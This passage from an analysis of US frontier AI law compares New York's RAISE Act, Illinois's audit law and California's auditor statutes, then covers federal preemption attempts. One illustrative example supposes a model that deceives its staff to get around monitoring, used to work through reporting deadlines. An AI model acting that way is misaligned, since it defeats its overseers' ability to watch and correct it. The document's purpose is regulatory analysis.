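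The amendment also dropped the clause on distilled models and adopted SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, which excludes a theft of model weights that has not yet harmed anyone. New York kept the bill's 72-hour reporting deadline, but the final Act requires reports of far fewer events than S. 6953-A.

One change widened the law by lowering the threshold for a catastrophic risk from 100 deaths or serious injuries in the original bill to more than 50 in the final Act. Because the Act no longer bans anything based on that risk, the lower threshold affects only what developers must assess and disclose.

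The start date moved as well, from the ninetieth day after the bill became law to 1 January 2027.

### What New York will require in 2027

Like California's SB 53, the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a safety framework from large frontier developers and a transparency report from every frontier developer that releases a new model. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls these documents identical to California's.

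The framework requirements in New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 are nearly identical. They cover the same topics, but California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" them, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. This could matter because the main weakness of SB 53 is that a company can protect itself by promising little. New York's attorney general could argue that a framework full of generalities does not comply, and failure to publish a compliant framework is a violation. No court has yet considered the wording.

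The reporting period is shorter than California's and may also start sooner. A developer has 72 hours from determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it risks missing the deadline if it waits for its engineers to finish investigating. The developer may amend its first report if it is incomplete. The separate 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

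A new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers, will receive these reports. Large developers must also send it summaries of risks from internal use every three months unless it agrees to a different schedule, whereas in California they need only give notice of the change. Each year from 2028, the New York office must send the governor and legislative leaders a report that includes anonymised information on incidents.

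The office's power to make rules could be the most important difference from California. The office may consider requiring additional reports or publications that would further safety and transparency, and the Act mentions information about what happened after an incident and the delivery of safety frameworks to the office. New York could therefore require more disclosure without new legislation. A new release ban would be much harder to justify under this power, because the clause concerns reporting and publication and the legislature had just removed such a ban.

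The Act's only prohibition on developing, deploying or operating a frontier model bars a large frontier developer from doing so in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with the office. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, three contacts and its main owners. For a private company, the main owners are everyone who holds a stake of 5 percent or more, or held one in the previous five years. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially.

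This is registration rather than licensing, because a company may release a model without the office judging it first. Companies that file also pay a share of the office's running costs, and their names go on a public list. After notice and a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file. A year's delay would cost $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company in this class, though the state may also seek other penalties.

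Only the attorney general can seek the $1 million and $3 million penalties for breaching the main duties, and, as in California, only from large developers. The final Act omits the whistleblower section in S. 6953-A, which covered contractors and unpaid advisers, so employees in New York will have to rely on the state's general employment law.

The RAISE Act exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities. It applies to models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, so having no office in New York does not exempt a California company if New Yorkers can use its model.

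### Illinois and the yearly audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year. The rest of the law closely follows California's and New York's. Illinois took the 72-hour deadline, the registration duty and the penalties from New York, and the whistleblower protection for safety staff from California.

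The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit requirement to large frontier developers, which it defines by the same compute and revenue thresholds as California. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. Much of the clause matches, almost word for word, the audit provision in New York's S. 6953-A, which New York left out of its final law.

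The auditor must determine whether the company has "substantially complied" with the Act's section on frameworks and disclosure, which includes the duties to publish a framework and carry it out. It must describe any material departures, the reasons for them and how the company could improve. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority.

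This is a compliance audit. If a framework promises three tests before release and the company runs only two, the auditor can report that, but it need not consider whether three were enough. Such an audit would still have been useful in the dispute over OpenAI's missing risk ratings. If the May document was OpenAI's framework under the law, an auditor with access to internal records would have had to determine whether the company had made the ratings and whether leaving them out was a material departure. In California, an advocacy group took up that question, working from published documents.

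Incident reports and whistleblower protection are covered in other sections of the Act, outside the audit's formal scope. An auditor can still examine how a company handles incidents, because the framework must cover this. But the Act does not directly require the auditor to check whether the company reported every incident it should have.

The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not tie payment to the result. Illinois does not license or assign auditors, so the company still chooses and pays its own, which may put pressure on the auditor's independence. The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditing has long-established rules, but frontier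 safety has nothing as settled, so the first auditors will have to work out much of the method themselves.

A company must give its auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and can forbid copying or note-taking. These restrictions protect model weights and trade secrets, but they could make it harder for an auditor to defend a critical finding later.

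Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It must send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, the state's disaster agency. The company can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

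Illinois officials may ask for access to the report, but the Illinois Act lets the company keep those redactions in the copy they see. S. 6953-A would have allowed only the redactions that federal law required when New York officials asked for the report. The Illinois rule is a serious weakness, because regulators may most need the passages that a company most wants to withhold from the public. The California report of November 2026 proposed giving regulators the unredacted findings.

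An unfavourable audit carries no penalty of its own, but a company does face one if it skips the audit or fails to follow its framework. In the second case, the auditor's report would give the attorney general a good starting point. The published copy would also help customers, investors and journalists, who have no power to demand records.

In Illinois, the state disclosure and whistleblower duties begin in January 2027 and the framework and audit duties in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The incident-reporting section sets no later date, so it should also apply from 2027. Delaying the framework duty matters little for companies that already publish a framework under California law, but delaying the audit duty means that no state will require an outside compliance check during 2027.

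### How far the three laws diverge

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 |
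| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general sues | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general sues | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the attorney general, who also sues |
| Maximum penalty for the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
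| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |

Lawyers have drawn opposite conclusions from these differences. Davis Wright Tremaine sees the three laws as a "de facto national compliance standard", while Levi and colleagues see Illinois as adding to a patchwork. *New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI Laws* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the differences between those two states' laws as minor but meaningful, and treats the convergence as more important.

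New York, Illinois and California define a reportable incident in the same way but set different reporting deadlines. Suppose that at nine o'clock on Monday, 1 March 2027, a large developer learns that one of its models has deceived staff to get around monitoring. This happened outside any test, and the developer already has enough evidence to reasonably believe that the deception materially raised catastrophic risk. The developer must report to the New York office, the Illinois agency and the Illinois attorney general by nine o'clock on Thursday. If Monday also counts as the date of discovery under California law, its report to the Office of Emergency Services is due by 16 March.

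One investigation would be enough for all three states. New York and Illinois both require the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies and a short, plain account of it, so the company could sensibly write one report by Thursday and send it to California as well. It would have to change its internal procedures to meet the 72-hour deadline, but the longer California deadline would then hardly matter. If California's legislature adopted the 48-hour deadline recommended in November 2026, the company would have to prepare for that one instead.

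The same approach works for most of the published documents. A developer can write one framework in the detail New York asks for and use it everywhere. It can also publish the risk summaries from its transparency reports for everyone in a machine-readable format, as Illinois requires. By copying one another, these three states have largely avoided the disagreements over key definitions and scope that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns of among American states.

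A large developer has to register separately in New York and Illinois. It has to file ownership information every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, keep both filings current, and pay a share of each regulator's costs. California has no such filing. The administrative burden is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, but it would grow if many more states did the same.

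The audit is the only substantial requirement that Illinois adds. A company cannot meet it by reusing a document written for California, because it requires new work, outside access to confidential records and a public report. If the company uses a single framework nationwide, the audit will in effect check the promises it has made in all three states. Officials in California and New York will be able to read the published version even though their own laws do not require an audit.

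The laws could diverge more if the federal government set its own reporting standard. California and New York allow their regulators to accept a federal incident-reporting rule that is equivalent to theirs or stricter. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if that standard also requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A federal rule that covered only incident reports could therefore replace the reporting rules in California and New York, but a company would still have to meet the full Illinois law.

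## Outside auditors and liability: California's SB 813 and AB 1405

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate expert auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and sets rules for their conduct. Neither law requires frontier developers to undergo an audit. Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an auditor from 2028, but it will not license the auditors.

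The original, more radical version of SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI models and given companies with certified models some protection in court.

### Regulatory markets

The basic idea goes back to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a law professor and economist. They argued that governments lack the speed and expertise to write detailed technical rules for AI, while self-regulation gives the public no way to hold companies to account.

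Under their proposal, the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses private regulators, which devise their own methods for achieving it. Every company in the industry must hire one of these regulators but can choose which, so the regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government supervises the regulators and can revoke the licence of one whose clients miss the target.

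This works best for harms that happen often enough to count. A government can compare the crash rates of two fleets of cars, but frontier models might go years without a catastrophe whether their verifier is lenient or strict. Officials would then have to judge the verifiers by their methods, which takes much of the expertise the government was hoping to get from outside.

Hadfield advised on California's November 2026 report, whose proposal for state standards and licensed verifiers resembles her original model. The law Newsom signed in September is much weaker. It provides for official recognition of verifiers, but it sets no outcome for them to enforce and does not require companies to use them.

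### How SB 813 changed

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in February 2025. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes an early version in which multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs) could certify AI systems. If someone sued over harm involving a certified model, the developer would have benefited from a legal presumption. Certification was voluntary, but the presumption gave companies a strong reason to seek it.

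The January 2026 version of SB 813 centred on a state commission (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 813*, 2026). Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, sponsored the bill. By July, the bill called for the commission to write two sets of standards (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026). Ordinary auditors would have checked whether a system met the minimum required by state law. Independent verification organizations (IVOs), which the committee's staff called "super-auditors", would have judged whether it went substantially further.

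The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a commission of seven people could not know enough to set standards for medicine, banking, transport and every other field that uses AI. Legislators removed the commission and the two sets of standards before the bill passed. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the work to the Government Operations Agency, which must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

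The agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs. It must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is free from control by the company it assesses. Applicants must disclose the benchmarks and methods they intend to use. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, taking account of misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

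Each IVO will report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its funding or governance. SB 813 doesn't require it to report its findings on any particular model. An IVO could therefore discover a serious danger, tell only its client, and still comply with SB 813.

The statutory deadline for the criteria is 1 January 2028, but the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom issued nine days after signing the bills, moved it up to 1 May 2027. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said at the signing that industry could not be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, though frontier developers in California may still assess themselves for now.

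### What the registry adds

AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors than SB 813. From 1 January 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California must be registered, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The executive order requires the registry to open by 1 December 2027, so auditors will have about a year to join before registration becomes compulsory.

Registration works mostly by disclosure. An auditor must list its certifications, describe its services and supply a standard operating procedure, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. It must keep its reports for ten years, and each report must state the audit's scope, results and limitations, and the steps needed to correct any deficiencies. An auditor may not review its own earlier work, or take on an audit if a financial or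 business interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity.

Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the auditor may not retaliate against employees who do so. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. This gives the state some control over bad auditors, but registration is weak evidence that an auditor is good, because expertise is tested only for IVO designation, which is optional.

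A covered AI audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. An audit of a developer's compliance with SB 53 would qualify. A laboratory that only tests whether a model can help design a weapon might not need to register, because its tests might not examine any legally required control.

SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September, requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbot operators, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. These audits may give new auditing firms income and experience before any law requires audits of frontier AI, but checking a chatbot's protections for children is poor training for judging whether a model could escape its developer's control.

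### Following the plan and having a good plan

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to testing whether novices can make a pathogen with a new model's help, and says it will release the model if they do no better than novices using a search engine. A compliance audit would establish whether the company ran this test and acted on the result. To judge adequacy, an auditor would also have to consider whether the test had enough participants, whether they had enough time and whether it should have included trained biologists.

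The first job is easier because the auditor can compare the company's records with its promises. But it doesn't fix the main weakness of SB 53, since a developer can pass by promising little. The second job addresses that weakness but requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable.

The July version of SB 813 called for advanced standards covering whether a company's precautions were adequate and whether the remaining risk was appropriate given a system's uses and the severity of possible harm. The enacted law omits those criteria. An independent verification organization (IVO) needs expertise in assessing risk and can tell a client that its safeguards are too weak, but it has no standard of adequacy in the law to apply.

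Newsom's executive order asked whether outsiders should verify developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments against standards that an independent verification organization (IVO) considered adequate. The November report responded that the state should set the baseline itself. This is a better division of work because how much risk the public should bear is a political question, and a private firm has no special authority to answer it, however good its engineers are.

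Anthropic has proposed an arrangement between the two kinds of audit. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic wants outside evaluators to read a developer's unredacted risk report, test its most capable models and publish a review. The evaluators would assess whether the company's reasoning was sound and its redactions justified, and state any disagreement about the level of risk. Anthropic would itself be subject to these reviews, so it has an interest in their design. Evaluators could start before officials agreed on a limit for acceptable risk, which is an advantage, but a critical review would not by itself stop a release.

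### What liability already does

Liability applies after harm occurs, but the prospect of paying damages can make a company more careful beforehand. It also needs no new statute, because under ordinary negligence law an injured person can win a lawsuit against a developer by proving that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury.

Both points are hard to prove against an AI company. Courts have little experience of what a careful frontier developer does, and the evidence is mostly in the company's own files. If a criminal misused the model, the developer will argue that the criminal caused the harm. The largest accidents could also cause more damage than a company can pay for. A developer just above SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million would need two years' gross revenue to cover $1 billion of damage. Once damage exceeds what a company can pay, the threat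 of a lawsuit adds little deterrence, which is a good reason to have preventive rules as well.

A statutory duty can make the plaintiff's case easier. SB 1047 would have written a duty of reasonable care into law for the attorney general to enforce. In private suits, California courts can presume negligence when a company breaks a statute and causes the kind of injury the statute aims to prevent. SB 813 provides that failing to meet a standard under it does not, by itself, make a company liable.

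A safe harbour instead helps the defendant by protecting a company that has met an approved standard. The strength of that protection can vary greatly. For example, an attacker might use an AI model to disable a hospital's computers, and the hospital might then sue the model's developer, which had passed an outside audit.

- Under SB 813 as enacted, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The hospital can reply that the auditor never tested for this kind of attack.
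- Under a rebuttable presumption, the court would start from the position that the developer had been careful, and the hospital would have to produce evidence that it had not.
- Under full immunity, the hospital would lose even if the developer's engineers had warned of the attack and managers had ignored them.

Mondaq reads the enacted clause as suggesting that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The clause may change very little, because a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care would normally consider its precautions anyway. The clause also requires only that an audit took place, not that the company passed it. An unfavorable audit that managers ignored could become the hospital's best evidence against the company.

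Supporters of stronger protection reasonably argue that a careful developer should win a negligence case, but may spend years and a great deal of money doing so. A jury that has seen the damage may also think the danger was more obvious than it was. A safe harbour offers developers certainty in exchange for accepting outside scrutiny. Without a safe harbour, SB 813 gives them much less reason to volunteer.

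Immunity for certified developers can leave the legal standard of care stuck at whatever the auditor approved. If a developer discovers a new danger the week after certification, ordinary negligence law gives it a reason to act, but immunity would weaken that reason. Immunity can also end a lawsuit before the plaintiff obtains internal documents, so the public may never learn what went wrong.

Some proposals would protect developers from liability if they disclose information about their products, without requiring an outside audit. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in Congress in June 2025, would protect developers when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their product and an error in the product harms a client. The developer would have to publish technical documentation and would lose the protection if it had been reckless. A patient could still sue the doctor,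 but a claim against the developer would fail if the developer had only been careless.

SB 813's drafters were right to drop the presumption for frontier models, at least for now. The presumption would have given an auditor's approval great legal weight before anyone had shown it was reliable, and would have made lenient auditors much more valuable to their clients.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

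Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which supports AB 1405, told legislators that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements", according to Citizen Portal. But the history of financial auditing also gives reasons for caution. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001, and in 2000 it earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. Credit-rating agencies, which the sellers of mortgage securities chose and paid, gave top ratings to many securities that failed in the 2007–2008 financial crisis.

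SB 813 prohibits the crudest form of this conflict, a fee that depends on the result of the assessment. An IVO may still take payment from the company it assesses at reasonable market rates, so it has a reason to please a client that might hire it again. AB 1405 also became weaker on this point. Earlier versions barred an auditor from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final law bars this only during the auditor's work on the audit. The law also bars an audit firm from assigning someone to audit work that the person was responsible for at the company within the past year.

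An audit can be useful even when the client pays for it. After Enron, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies and banned those auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Companies still pay for their own audits, and investors still rely on them. But a large accounting firm has thousands of clients and can afford to lose one. There are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, so losing one as a client could cost a specialist evaluator a large part of its income. In this respect AI evaluators look more like the rating agencies, which depended on a small number of banks for much of their mortgage business.

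Good evidence from another field supports the November report's suggestion that officials assign the auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues describe an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Some plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors, as usual. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

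The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much assigning auditors would achieve alone. The researchers could also check an auditor's work by measuring the same chimney again, but there is no comparable way to measure the risk of losing control of a model. Even so, assigning auditors and paying them centrally removes a company's most direct way to reward a friendly auditor, and doing so does not depend on better safety tests. Anthropic's proposal for government or pooled funding would serve a similar purpose.

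If verifiers were assigned, they would no longer compete for customers, which is part of how regulatory markets are meant to work. That is a small loss if customers mainly want an easy pass. The political difficulty may be a bigger problem. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to certain securities, but the final law directed regulators to study the idea, and they never adopted it.

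### Too few auditors and unsettled tests

Opponents of AB 1405, including the Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet, described the AI auditing profession as "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked agreed procedures and sufficient resources. By July 2026, legislators had removed audit requirements from SB 53 and from bills on health care and companion chatbots. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought the main obstacle to such requirements was the lack of rules on who could audit and by what standards.

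The shortage of auditors is a reason to phase in a mandate rather than wait for the profession to grow by itself, because few people will build an auditing firm when no company has to hire one. SB 813 and AB 1405 at least settle who may call themselves qualified before a mandate creates a rush of business. Illinois's 2028 deadline should also create some demand. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 calling for standards for independent evaluators, so such rules have some support among the people who would have to follow them.

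A shortage of verifiers would weaken the threat to revoke a licence, however. If only three organizations could assess a frontier model and the law required an assessment, removing one would put great pressure on the other two. Officials might tolerate poor work to keep the system running. California would need to train or fund new verifiers before it could revoke licences freely.

Immature tests are harder to fix with money. Successful audits of algorithms have usually addressed a narrow question about a system with one job. The committee's analysis cites an airline booking program that put American Airlines flights at the top of its results even when they were longer or more expensive. An auditor could demonstrate this by running searches. A frontier model has no single job, and an auditor who finds no dangerous ability may have asked the wrong questions.

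Evaluators can therefore be more confident when they find a danger than when they find none. Even with today's methods, outside testing is useful for warning of dangers, but it is much less suitable for certifying safety. SB 813 leaves room for methods to improve, since the agency must review its criteria regularly and applicants can propose their own tests. But if verifiers use different tests and companies choose among them, a company can pick the test it is most likely to pass. TechNet fears similar confusion between states, citing an IVO bill in Ohio and a pilot program in Connecticut. A common minimum set of tests would limit both problems while leaving verifiers free to add harder tests.

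## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress can override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, because under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution a valid federal law preempts a state law that conflicts with it. Opponents of state AI regulation have sought such a federal law since the spring of 2025, and President Trump has tried to achieve some of the same effect without one. Congress had not enacted one by 29 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

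### The moratorium and the defence bill

The first attempt was Section 43201(c) of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the Republicans' tax and spending bill of 2025. According to *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026), the clause would have imposed a ten-year moratorium on state and local regulation of AI models and systems. It included no federal safety rules to replace the state and local ones. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act less than three weeks before the Senate voted on the clause, and SB 53 was still a bill.

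Senators first tried to save the moratorium by weakening it. They cut it to five years and applied it only to states that wanted a share of $500 million in new federal money for AI infrastructure and broadband, according to The Markup's *State AI Regulations Safe After Senate Strips Moratorium From Big Beautiful Bill* (2025). The flat prohibition thus became a condition on a grant, which a state could avoid by turning down the money.

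The compromise collapsed, and at 4:24 a.m. on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium clause, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against, according to the log of the Senate Daily Press Gallery (2025). Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, had sponsored the amendment. Trump signed the bill without the moratorium on 4 July.

Hung calls the vote a clear rejection, which is true of this clause, but the margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption in general. Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to find a compromise, must have voted with the majority, and by December he was again supporting a moratorium. Still, a majority of Republican governors had written to Congress against the clause, as had parents whose children had died as a result of online harms, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

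On 18 November 2025 Trump asked Congress to put "one Federal Standard" into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, or to pass it separately. Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass, so members are reluctant to reject it over a single clause. But CFO Dive reported bipartisan resistance in the states, including from Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who called preemption "a subsidy to Big Tech". Congress passed the defence bill without the standard.

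### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and directs several federal bodies to act against state laws that conflict with that policy.

- The attorney general must create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
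- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
- States on that list are to lose access to part of the money in the federal broadband programme, the "non-deployment" funds. Other agencies must consider making their own grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce its AI law.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state rules.
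- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".

The item about truthful outputs was aimed mainly at Colorado's 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems. The FCC standard matters more to frontier developers because SB 53 and similar state laws mostly require reporting and disclosure.

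An executive order can't preempt a state statute by itself, because it directs executive branch officials, not state legislators, state attorneys general or AI companies. The Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, treaties and federal laws precedence over state law. A federal agency's regulation can also override state law, but only if Congress has given the agency the power to make it. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) contrasts the order with airline deregulation and the Clean Air Act, where Congress itself took powers away from the states.

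Everything in the order therefore depends on a court or an existing statute. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law is already unlawful. The broadband penalty applies only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", so it depends on the conditions Congress attached to the grants. The FCC would need to find authority over AI developers in statutes written for telephones, broadcasting and other communications, and a court might well doubt that those statutes grant it.

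The threat to withhold money can work even without a court ruling, because a state may drop a bill rather than risk losing a grant. In December 2025, Senate Democrats led by Ed Markey introduced a bill to block the order, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. The Justice Department created its task force on 9 January 2026.

### Utah, the March framework and Colorado

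The administration had more success against Utah's HB 286, which had not yet become law. The bill, by the Republican representative Doug Fiefia, used the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it would have required large developers to publish a safety plan, report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and have a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach. It would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue.

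On 12 February 2026 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the Utah Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. The letter had no legal force, and the bill might have failed anyway. Still, the letter did more to stop a frontier AI law than the task force has done. It also went further than the December order, which had told the president's advisers not to propose preempting state child safety laws. The bill does not seem to have hurt Fiefia politically, since he beat a sitting state senator in the June Republican primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5.

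On 20 March the White House published the legislative framework that the order had called for. The framework is a recommendation that Congress adopt a "minimally burdensome national standard", and it changes nothing until Congress acts. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

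The Justice Department's first target was Colorado. The state's 2024 law would have required developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or medical care, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to stop the law taking effect, and the department asked to join the case two weeks later, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). The department relied entirely on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, arguing that companies could avoid unequal outcomes only by treating people differently by race or sex. It did not plead either ground the order had named, interstate commerce or existing federal regulation.

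Colorado replaced the law on 14 May, before the court ruled. The new version relies mainly on notices to the public, and EPIC complained that it dropped important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have sped up the change, though the timing alone does not prove it. Even a federal victory on equal protection would have had little effect on SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, because their duties do not concern discrimination.

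### The FTC's theory of preemption

The order gave the FTC until March to issue its policy statement, but the commission did not vote to seek comments on a draft until 1 July 2026. The draft's argument starts from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. AI companies tell their customers, openly or by implication, that their products try to give accurate answers. A company that secretly steers the answers towards some other goal therefore deceives those customers. If a state law forces the company to do this, the company cannot obey both the state law and Section 5, so federal law overrides the state law. The FTC (2026) describes such a state law as "impliedly preempted", meaning that Congress displaced it without saying so.

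The argument depends on the secrecy, because a company that can tell users it adjusts its model to comply with Colorado law can usually obey both laws at once. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) makes this point but also suggests a reply. Courts sometimes strike down a state law that merely obstructs a federal law's purpose, and the FTC could argue that Colorado's law pushes companies towards changes that are hard to disclose fully. The digital rights group EFF (2026) told the FTC that the agency had no power to preempt state laws that Congress had left alone, and that judging which AI answers are accurate enough would itself violate the First Amendment.

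The theory fits frontier safety laws poorly. SB 53 does not require a model to give any particular answer. A developer might train its model to refuse questions about making pathogens because its own safety framework calls for that, but the framework is public, so nobody could easily describe the refusal as a hidden distortion.

In early September, PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* reported that the FTC had not finalised the statement or said when it would. In a final version, the commission would tell companies how it reads the law, but judges would still have to decide whether that reading was right.

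### Interstate commerce and free speech

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts have long inferred from this that, even when Congress has not legislated, a state may not discriminate against outside businesses or place a burden on interstate trade that is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefit. In the Colorado case, xAI argued that the law covered any system that affected even one resident of the state, and that compliance might mean retraining its model for the entire country.

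That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, although nearly all of the affected farms were in other states. A state law is not invalid just because companies elsewhere have to change what they do. SB 53 treats Californian and outside developers alike, and a developer can use one framework in every state, so it would be hard to argue that the burden is excessive. A cap on automated AI research, which California's November report proposed, would be more vulnerable. A developer can't run its research at one speed for California and another for Texas, so California would in practice be setting a national limit.

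There are two free speech arguments, one about what a model produces and one about what a company must publish about itself. xAI made the first when it claimed that Colorado would force it to make its chatbot, Grok, express the state's view of fairness. The second is more relevant to frontier laws. Courts readily accept duties to disclose plain facts about a product, but they are more suspicious of duties to state opinions on controversial subjects. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X against a California law that required platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

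SB 53 falls between those cases. The date of an incident is a fact, but a company's assessment of whether its model could cause a catastrophe is partly an opinion. California has a good defense, because the developer chooses its own thresholds and the state favors no particular conclusion. If a judge did find a problem, it would most likely be in the duty to publish risk assessments, while incident reports to a state office look much safer.

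A court has ruled in at least one challenge to a state AI law, but it did not address any of these questions. xAI sued Minnesota in July 2026 over a ban on "nudification", the use of AI to make realistic nude images of real people. On 4 September the judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law was signed to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026). He also held that the balance of harms tipped "steeply" towards the state. He did not discuss whether the ban violates the First Amendment, and xAI appealed the same day. At the end of November, no court appeared to have ruled in a task force case or on the FTC's theory.

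### One rulebook or fifty

The best argument for a single national rule is that a company trains a frontier model once and releases it everywhere, whereas an insurer can sell different policies in different states. The strictest large state therefore sets the standard for the whole country, and people elsewhere have no vote on it. The dangers are also national, and the federal government has the weapons experts and the classified intelligence. A coalition that signed Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asked Congress to suspend certain state laws temporarily while it wrote a lasting framework.

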